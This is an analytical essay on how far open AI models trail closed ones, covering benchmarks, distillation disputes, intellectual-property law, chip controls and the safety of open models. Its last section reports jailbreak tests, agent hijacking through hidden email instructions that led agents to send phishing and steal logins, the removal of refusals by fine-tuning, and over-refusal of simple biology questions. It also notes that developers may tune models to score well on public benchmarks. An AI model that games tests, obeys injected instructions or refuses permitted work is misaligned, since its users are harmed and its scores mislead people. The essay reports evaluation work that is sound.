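Other results fit this pattern. According to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*, Mozilla found in mid-2026 that open models matched closed ones on coding, following instructions and general knowledge. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of agents, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a test that probably few developers prepare for.

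### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every D months, a leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as a follower L months behind. One way to measure capability is by task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes half the time. With Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months for the lag and a doubling time of 5.5 months, the leader's task length is 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times the follower's. When the leader can do tasks that take a person ten hours, the follower can do tasks that take about 5.7 hours.

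The doubling time may be shorter than that. scaling01 estimates about four months for software engineering, which would raise the ratio to 2.1 and limit the follower to 4.7-hour tasks. If the follower is also seven months behind, as GLM-5.2 was on AISI's long attack, the ratio would be 3.4 and the follower could do only three-hour tasks.

This calculation assumes that followers are as far behind on long tasks as they are on the index. AISI's results suggest that they might be further behind on long tasks, which matter most for automating a job. If so, Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months understates their lag on those tasks.

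A lag of the same length also means a bigger difference in ability than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so four months of progress at the new pace equals about seven and a half months at the old one.

### What happened when the test changed

In September 2026, NeuronFeed published figures from Mozilla's report in which Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, only 4 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index, moving about 60% of it to private tests or tests with hidden answers. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. Counting only open models whose weights were already out, the gap was 26 points. Developers sometimes announce an open model weeks before they publish its weights, so the "best open model"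 may be one that nobody can download yet.

One explanation is that open models had learned the old tests. This can happen by accident if the questions and answers are on web pages in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also train a model on similar questions and keep whatever changes raise the score. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and that open models' developers may be working harder to raise scores on public ones. If so, the old three-point gap understated how far behind open models were.

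But the revision also changed what the index measures. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests that Artificial Analysis added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Copying would leave a model weak in this area, as it did the ChatGPT imitations that Gudibande and colleagues made. A model free of contamination could therefore still lose points on the new index because it knows less.

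The points may not be comparable either. If the new tests are harder, they may spread the best models further apart, so 12 points on the new scale might be a smaller difference than it looks. The overall scores aren't enough to separate these effects, so someone would have to run the same models on public and private versions of the same tasks.

By late November the gap had grown to 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. This part of the increase is easier to explain, since American companies had released better models in the meantime. The leader's score depends on how much computing it uses. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led only on its maximum setting. One setting lower, it tied with its main rivals at 62, which would make the gap 15 points.

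An 18-point gap is consistent with Raschka's lag of three months because the leading models improved a lot in that time. He used a different Artificial Analysis index, which keeps a common scale over time because the tests in the main index change between versions. On that scale, Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The best closed model had been at Kimi's level as recently as the start of September.

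Kimi K3 isn't behind at everything. It came first in the WebDev Arena, where people judge web pages built by models, and was level with Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips. For a company that needs one of these skills, there may be no lag.

### Is the gap closing?

Some evidence suggests the gap is closing. yaroslavvb found that the lag on the old Artificial Analysis index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 2 to 3.5 months by the middle of 2026. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking also fell, from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to 4 to 7 months in 2026. AISI's estimates are better evidence than most because it runs its own tests.

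Epoch AI's average gap widened slightly, from three months to four. The first figure covers almost three years and the second only five months, so slow progress by open models in one spring could explain the difference. According to Mozilla figures reported by Business Standard (2026), DeepSeek's R1 nearly closed the gap in scores by February 2025, but the gap then grew to 3.3 percentage points as closed reasoning models improved.

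Both sets of results fit the cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe, in which leaders jump ahead at the start of each era and others then catch up. They count three eras so far: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They tested the main models of each era on the benchmarks of the time and found that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before.

The evidence that catch-up time is halving covers three eras, which give only two halvings, and Cloutier and colleagues admit that their choice of models is subjective. They also measure how long followers take to match the first closed model of an era, which is easier than matching the best closed model available at the time. If leaders start new eras more often, followers could catch up faster in each era and still spend just as much of their time behind.

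AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The open model GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that this result doesn't predict how long open models will take to match them.

### Two forecasts that disagree

The lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. On 22 June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to that trend in *Prediction* (2026). If the trend continued, the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026.

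He didn't really believe the forecast, because when he repeated the calculation for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months throughout the period. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. An index that included a lot of coding therefore made open models look about to catch up overall, when they had mainly caught up on coding.

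On December 3, Raschka published figures that put the best open model 93 days behind. He used a different index, so this isn't an exact test of the straight-line projection, but no index discussed here showed a lag at or near zero. Dborin's flat average of five months has held up better, but it averages numbers that were moving in opposite directions, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a law.

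scaling01's projections, from July, disagree in the same way. If trends continued on the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027. On the Epoch index, the Chinese trend never catches the American one. These projections use similar methods on the same companies, and whether China wins depends on which index someone puts in.

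In November, Tom's Hardware started from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, because Chinese companies are now finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies are making their models harder to distill. As evidence, it cited reports that Z.ai had delayed its releases and that DeepSeek was struggling with the new defenses.

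Tom's Hardware doesn't explain how these developments add up to nine months rather than seven or 12. Epoch AI found that, on hacking alone, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, but Tom's Hardware describes this as a general gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The nine-month figure is therefore a guess about what will happen if the restrictions work. It isn't absurd, since Chinese models have been as much as 14 months behind at times since 2023.

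A better way to estimate the future gap is to pick a closed model and forecast when followers will match it, because the usual lag only covers levels that followers have already reached. scaling01 tried this with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. If each company's trend continued, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on 23 December and Z.ai on 31 December, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the announcement. The trend for China as a whole gave 11 months.

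Kimi K3.1 Pro may have matched Mythos Preview sooner, after about seven months. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Claude Fable 5, and Raschka's figures put K3.1 Pro above Fable 5 when its weights came out on 4 November. However, scaling01's estimate uses the Epoch index and Raschka's figures don't, and K3 did much worse on the Epoch index than on Artificial Analysis's indexes.

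### What the measures miss

Leading developers have models that the public can't use. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, while the public got Fable 5 only in June. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December, counting from Fable 5's release. If that early Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was about 282 days behind what Anthropic had internally.

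Followers also have private models, so the true lag isn't always longer than the public one. If both sides hold a model back for three months, the two lags are the same. But scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month, and that they had held back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty over the models' dangerous abilities. A leader that stops releasing its best models will appear to lose its lead, even if it is moving further ahead.

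The open models are cheaper to run, which can partly offset their lag. AISI estimates that one long attack run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could run V4-Pro 71 times. Repeated runs help if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

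These lags are all for very large models, and the smaller ones that most people can run are further behind. In late November, Qwen 3.8-27B, from Alibaba, and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, each scored 20 on the revised Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Fable 5.2. Both smaller models can run on a good home computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year. That estimate is older than the revised index, and if small models' scores also come partly from public tests, the real delay for a home computer is longer.

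## Can intellectual-property law or secrecy stop the copying?

Followers would probably be further behind if leaders could stop them from copying. American law protects a developer well against someone who steals its weights, but much less against someone who pays for its model's answers and trains another model on them. According to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026), no court had published a decision on this kind of distillation as of May 2026. Leaders therefore rely mostly on technical defenses, and on governments that can restrict access to chips and punish foreign companies.

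### Copyright

Copyright protects works that people create. The US Copyright Office won't register material that a machine produced without human creative control, and it usually doesn't count writing a prompt as enough control. It compares a prompt to the instructions someone gives a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that the companies selling a model's answers probably don't own them, and that if anyone does, it is the user who wrote an unusually creative prompt.

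They think weights probably have no copyright either. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but a program sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't cover methods of operation. Copyright does cover object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer runs, even though people can't read it, but object code comes from software that programmers write, and nobody writes a model's weights. Other scholars have raised similar doubts about weights under Canadian and European law.

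A developer could instead claim that its model contains copyrighted works from the training data. Few developers would want to argue this, because authors and publishers are suing them on the same grounds.

Whether copying text infringes copyright can depend on who wrote it. Ross built a legal search engine to replace Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. It trained the engine on memos containing the text of 25,000 Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court held that this was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. If an AI had written the headnotes, there would probably have been no copyright to infringe. So a company that copies 16 million AI answers to build a rival probably owes nothing under copyright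 law, even though Ross may owe damages for copying 25,000 headnotes.

### Patents and trade secrets

A patent on a training method would bar followers from using it, even if they discovered it independently. But the developer has to publish the method to get the patent, and the patent applies only in the countries that grant it. Patent offices often take about two years to grant one, several times as long as followers usually take to catch up. Followers also train their models in private, so the patent's owner would struggle to find out who was using the method.

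Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Tishler thinks the weights and training methods of closed models easily qualify, so a developer has a strong case against someone who steals them. Its case against a distiller is weaker because American law allows reverse engineering. A company may buy a competitor's product, study how it works and build its own, and paying for a model's answers and training a new model on them looks quite similar.

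Tishler gives two reasons why a court might see it differently. The distiller wants abilities that the developer deliberately kept on its own servers, and the distiller has usually agreed not to use the answers this way. She also cites *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeals case about a bot that collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a quote, but the court said that using a bot to collect more than any human could might still be improper.

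Tishler can easily imagine a court applying this to distillation, but the comparison isn't exact. Compulife's secret was a database, and collecting enough quotes copies a large part of it. Collecting millions of Claude's answers doesn't copy any of Claude's weights, though the answers can be used to train a different model to behave similarly.

Trade-secret law also does little to stop departing employees from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed, though a company can sue an engineer who takes files. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its staff to get its secrets. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she allowed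 xAI to amend its complaint.

### The terms a user accepts

A developer can also try to protect its model by contract. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have similar rules. Henderson and Lemley say that most American courts treat such terms as a contract if the company shows users a clear notice.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a user posts a model's answers online and a stranger trains on them, the stranger has not breached the contract. Open-weight licenses have the same weakness, because people often re-upload the models without the original terms.

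Even a user who did agree may not be bound. Federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit held in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* that claims under an ordinary two-party contract aren't equivalent, and many courts still follow that decision. Courts in the Second and Sixth Circuits have recently been more willing to find contract claims preempted. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing to be the hardest terms to enforce, because they would create a right that copyright law doesn't give, and because courts can refuse to enforce contracts that restrict competition.

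Two later rulings on AI training have different implications. In one, the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, a New York judge confirmed earlier opinions that copyright law preempts claims that a company unjustly enriched itself by training on someone else's material (Sookman, 2025).

In March 2026 a California judge let a similar claim continue, along with one for breach of contract. Reddit had sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, but the judge found that Reddit's user agreement created separate obligations. She sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026).

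Anthropic lost that argument, but the ruling might help it against distillers. If Reddit's terms can stop Anthropic from training on posts, Anthropic's terms may also stop Moonshot from training on Claude's answers. However, the judge decided only that copyright law didn't block Reddit's claims, not that Reddit was right.

Breaking a company's terms of service is not the same as hacking, either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people with lawful access to a computer system don't violate the federal hacking law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. The case is harder when someone the company has banned opens a new account under a false identity, since that access may not be lawful.

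When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. Developers had only suspended accounts.

### When the copier is abroad

A developer that could win in an American court might still be unable to stop a company in China. Sarah Tishler told The New York Times that it would be "very challenging" to deal with conduct there through a US court, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. The developer would have to show that the court has power over the foreign company, get evidence from servers in China and find property to collect damages from. A company that gives away its model weights may have little property in the United States.

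Suing the American companies that use the copy would be easier. Tishler imagines a startup that builds a product on an open model and later learns that the model's developer distilled it from a closed one. Under federal law, the startup might be liable for using a trade secret if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly. Public accusations against the model's developer might give it reason to know. If a leader won such a case, many American companies would probably stop using the accused models, even if the court never reached the company that did the copying.

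### The distillation dispute

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

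If that number is right, it is about 20 times as many examples as DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. But the 16 million were divided among three companies, and Anthropic could see only the questions and answers, not what the companies did with them. Tishler points out that developers also use other companies' models to check their own models' answers, which can look like distillation from outside.

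In April the White House accused China of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. American companies have done some distilling too. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to validate your own was standard practice.

American officials took their complaint to Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July. The Straits Times reports that the Americans warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials said distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments.

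In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of making distillation "the core" of their AI development, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the allegations. One of the few published details that outsiders can check is the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot announced K3 in July, so Fable 5 could have contributed only to the last weeks of K3's training. The timing is possible because developers usually distill late in training, but Fable 5's data can't explain most of K3's abilities. The agencies also list older American models that Moonshot allegedly used.

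In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. These documents are better evidence than anonymous claims because in them Chinese researchers and companies describe their own use of American models. But most of the examples involve smaller or specialized models, so they provide little evidence of how much Claude contributed to Kimi K3. A US official and people familiar with Chinese developers gave Reuters conflicting accounts of how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up.

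The documents show Beijing encouraging distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't show it ordering companies to copy American models. Chinese developers have reportedly asked their regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection.

Critics also accuse American companies of hypocrisy. Henderson and Lemley see some hypocrisy in claiming that training on the public's data is fair use while forbidding others to do the same. In July 2026 a federal court approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had copied without permission. As Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains, the court had earlier decided that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

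The leaders can reply that a distiller builds a direct competitor to the model it copies from, and that Ross lost partly because it built a competitor. But an author could say the same about a model that learned from her novels and now writes novels. This hypocrisy makes it harder for American companies to argue that they deserve stronger protection out of fairness, but it doesn't settle whether Moonshot broke a contract.

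### Technical defenses

A developer can make copying harder without going to court. It can hide the model's reasoning traces and show users only the answer or a short summary, as OpenAI did when it released o1-preview in September 2024. This keeps some of the most useful training data from competitors who want to copy the model.

Hiding the traces didn't stop followers for long. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and NovaSky could learn from Alibaba's free QwQ model. Once one good reasoning model's traces are visible, followers can learn from those, even if every other developer hides theirs. Hiding traces also prevents honest users from checking how a closed model reached its answer.

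A developer can also ask customers to prove who they are before they use its strongest models, and close accounts whose activity looks like data collection. Detecting that activity requires monitoring customers, which Henderson and Lemley warn can expose confidential information. The NSA, CISA and FBI want AI companies, cloud services and resellers to share what they find, since each sees only part of a large copying campaign.

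The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. Customers suspected by mistake would then get worse answers too. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, and distillers control 24,000 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. It would flag 21,600 distillers' accounts and about 100,000 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be honest. If the changes were subtle enough to fool a distiller, honest customers probably wouldn't notice them either.

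### Sanctions and chips

Governments can punish companies that American courts can't easily reach. On 23 July, after the Chengdu talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies whose covert distillation "cross[es] the line into IP theft" and to put them on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. The companies could then lose American suppliers and customers, but people would still have the weights they had already downloaded. Singh writes in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Chinese developers also worry that Washington might restrict or ban their open models.

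A follower with limited access to chips can still collect answers from a leading model, but it has less computing power to train on them and to serve customers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though its policy has not been consistent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption that the government would refuse licenses for certain chips with case-by-case review. In May the bureau clarified that companies headquartered in China also need licenses for chips at their foreign subsidiaries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this had been the rule since November 2023.

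Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers abroad. On 16 November 2026 the bureau announced rules to limit this. They require licenses for advanced chips in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, and cover foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies in restricted countries. Singh said the rules would take effect on 19 November.

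The rules may not last in this form. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes them as temporary, and Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that they came as President Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Suppose the new rules cut off all of it, and every Chinese developer lost the same share. After losing a share s, a developer needs algorithms that are 1/(1 − s) times as efficient to train the same model. If efficiency triples every year, the delay in months is:

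delay = 12 × log(1/(1 − s)) / log 3

Losing a quarter of their computing power would delay these developers by about three months, and losing a third by about four and a half, a large addition to a lag of three to seven months. But the rules are unlikely to cut off everything, and companies that rent most of their computing power would lose much more than those that own chips.

### Has any of this slowed followers?

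There is little good evidence that it has. The November rules are too new to have affected the models available in early December.

Some of the best evidence comes from the followers. DeepSeek's chief executive has complained about chip bans, and ByteDance reportedly accepted slower progress rather than distill rivals' models. These accounts suggest that followers need chips and benefit from distillation. They don't show that American defenses work, since ByteDance chose not to distill, and an executive might prefer to blame export controls for a delay. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai had postponed releases and that DeepSeek was struggling with new defenses. Those reports are consistent with these accounts, but companies postpone models for many reasons.

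Other evidence suggests that export controls have not kept restricted chips from some leading followers. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. He posted this on social media, so it needs confirmation.

Followers didn't obviously fall further behind while the controls were in force. AISI's estimate of how far they lag in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026. Followers might have caught up faster without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

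Chip limits may encourage copying. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers because their computing power is limited. A lagging developer with plenty of chips could run more of its own experiments.

### What weak protection does to incentives

If followers can copy a model quickly, its developer has less time to earn back what it spent. Suppose a model costs $2 billion, roughly what OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-5. After running costs, it earns $300 million a month until a cheap copy is available, and $50 million a month afterward. The developer replaces it after a year.

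| Months until the copy arrives | Earnings over the year | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $3.6 billion | $1.6 billion profit |
| 8 | $2.6 billion | $0.6 billion profit |
| 4 | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion loss |

In this example, the developer needs a lead of at least 5.6 months to break even. The monthly earnings are invented, and real leaders seem to be better off. Anthropic's revenue is large even though open models are only months behind, and the leading companies keep training new models. So there is no sign yet that weak protection has discouraged them from investing. It could if more large customers decide that the copies are good enough.

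Weak protection also gives leaders a reason to keep their research secret. Trade-secret law adds another, because a method loses that law's protection once its developer publishes it. Leaders publish less than they used to, but ordinary competition may explain this better than fear of distillation. OpenAI had already become secretive by the time it released GPT-4 in 2023, before the dispute with DeepSeek. More secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to study the safety of the strongest models. Henderson and Lemley say that restrictive terms of use already discourage some good-faith research.

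Copying may favor developers that spend nothing on safety. A careful leader pays for testing and monitoring out of its revenue, which cheap copies reduce, while a follower can skip both and charge less. This is plausible, but there is little public data on how much followers save this way. The advantage also depends on how followers catch up. If a leader spends an extra month testing a finished model before release, a rival doing its own research gains a month. A rival that trains on the leader's outputs doesn't, because it can't collect them until people outside the company can use the model.

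Falling prices, such as those on OpenRouter, are the best-documented of these effects, but copying is only one possible cause. Better algorithms, better chips and competition between companies running the same open models also lower prices, and the published figures don't separate the causes.

Strong enforcement could cause the opposite problem and leave the market to a few companies. The leading developers' terms forbid customers to build competing models, so a startup that wanted to train on a leader's outputs would need that competitor's permission. Enforcement could also reach startups that never tried to copy anyone, because ordinary web pages now contain answers from the leaders' models. If courts treated training on such pages as misappropriation, established companies could sue almost any newcomer.

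Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce their terms against competitors long before they enforce them against people who use models to cause harm. Courts have not yet enforced a ban in such terms, so there is no direct evidence for this. But they have good reason to expect it, because a company makes money by stopping a competitor and usually makes none by stopping a harassment campaign. Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures ban harmful uses directly, so that the same rule applies whether someone uses the original model or a copy.

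## Are cheap copies less safe than the originals?

A cheap copy could be less safe than the original because its developer gave it weaker safeguards, because anyone with its weights can remove its safeguards, or because copying loses some of the original's values. Testers have found weak safeguards in several leading Chinese open models, although some newer ones do better. People can certainly remove safeguards from open weights. There is much less evidence that copying itself makes a model less safe.

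### How well do Chinese models refuse?

Much of the public testing comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

CAISI asked DeepSeek and American models for help with openly malicious tasks, using a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's training to refuse. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

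CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents, for example by hiding instructions in an email that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole their users' login details.

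CAISI isn't a neutral party. The Trump administration told it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" that America was winning. A government body comparing foreign products with domestic ones may choose tests that favor the domestic ones. But the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss for that reason, and other researchers can download R1-0528 and test it themselves.

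The result applies to people who run DeepSeek's models themselves. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI used the weights rather than DeepSeek's own service. The test would have missed any filters DeepSeek adds to that service.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers made 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking. They tried 30 public jailbreaks on every model and reported the most effective one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak usually made its answers less detailed.

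However, GLM-5.2 refused none of the testers' ten tasks that involved building working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, which came without a malicious explanation. It seems to have learned in training to react more to malicious wording than to dangerous work. That is a serious weakness, since criminals don't have to explain what they are doing.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model could also score well by refusing too many questions. A columnist complains in Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* that Anthropic's Fable makes people use a weaker model even for simple biology questions. That policy may stop a few terrorists, but it also affects many biology students.

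The biggest improvement was in resistance to hijacking. CAISI tried 31 published attacks, and none ever hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept searching for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones.

The comparison with American models was uneven. CAISI tested those models with their system-level safeguards on, including separate filters that block dangerous requests. It tested the Chinese models without such filters, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them. Suppose two models are trained identically and would each answer 40% of dangerous requests. If one is behind a filter that blocks nine out of ten of those requests, its users get answers to only 4%. The other model looks ten times worse despite having the same training.

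CAISI's setup is a good way to find out what a user can get from each model, but it can't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic or OpenAI did. Safeguard results from Z.ai might help answer that, but it published none for GLM-5.2.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, reports that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks or break into a simulated company network. The test can't show that American safeguards are better, because the testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do.

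FAR.AI, a research group outside government, independently tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under one simple jailbreak, it complied with up to 99.4%, a weakness that testing only direct requests would have missed.

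There is fairly good evidence that leading Chinese open models have weak safeguards. But no one has proven that they are copies, and a developer that distills a model can still train the result to refuse dangerous requests.

### What a model can do without its safeguards

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its refusals by training it further. This applies to American open models as much as Chinese ones, and it would apply to Claude if someone stole its weights. The risk comes from publishing the weights, whether or not the model is a copy, so a follower that distills a leader's model but keeps its own weights private doesn't create this problem.

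The developer of an open model therefore needs to know both how often it refuses and what it could do for someone who removed the refusals and trained it to be more dangerous. OpenAI investigated the second question before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could give gpt-oss a lot of extra training but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Then they compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

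Even after this training, gpt-oss was less capable than o3 overall. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

The retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as the best open models or slightly better. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored three to five points above R1-0528. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would add little danger, and released them.

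Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss after giving it the kind of extra training an attacker would, which is a much better test than counting refusals. Their comparison may have overstated its danger relative to other open models, because they didn't give those models the same training. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and a future attacker may know better training methods.

Judging each release by how much danger it adds to existing open models is also risky. Suppose every new open model is three points more dangerous than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after ten releases the total has risen by 30 points. Someone has to decide how much total danger is acceptable, as well as how much one developer may add.

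### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous things by filtering its training data. An attacker who removes the model's refusals can then get less dangerous information from it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a list of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, call this filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

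The best results so far are in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did as well as ordinary ones on unrelated subjects, and they still had little knowledge of biological threats after further training on up to 300 million tokens of dangerous text. However, they could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so an attacker who can find the right documents, or give the model a search tool, would get around much of the protection.

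OpenAI filtered its training data less heavily and saw less benefit. It roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data but not in o4-mini's, a closed model with similar general abilities, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to be better at biology. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict. This isn't strong evidence against filtering, because the two models differ in other ways and removing half the material on a subject is very different from removing all of it.

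The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyber-related data from its training text and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified either number.

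The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but most attacks still worked. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts will succeed 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a single attempt with the unfiltered model. Retrying wouldn't help with any tasks that K3.1 Pro always fails.

A small fall is what we have good reason to expect, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether someone wants to fix it or exploit it. A model that learns to write and debug software well will therefore learn a lot about hacking. Biology may be easier to filter, because making a particular pathogen depends more on specific facts. The test may also have been too easy to show the full effect, since the unfiltered version already scored close to perfect.

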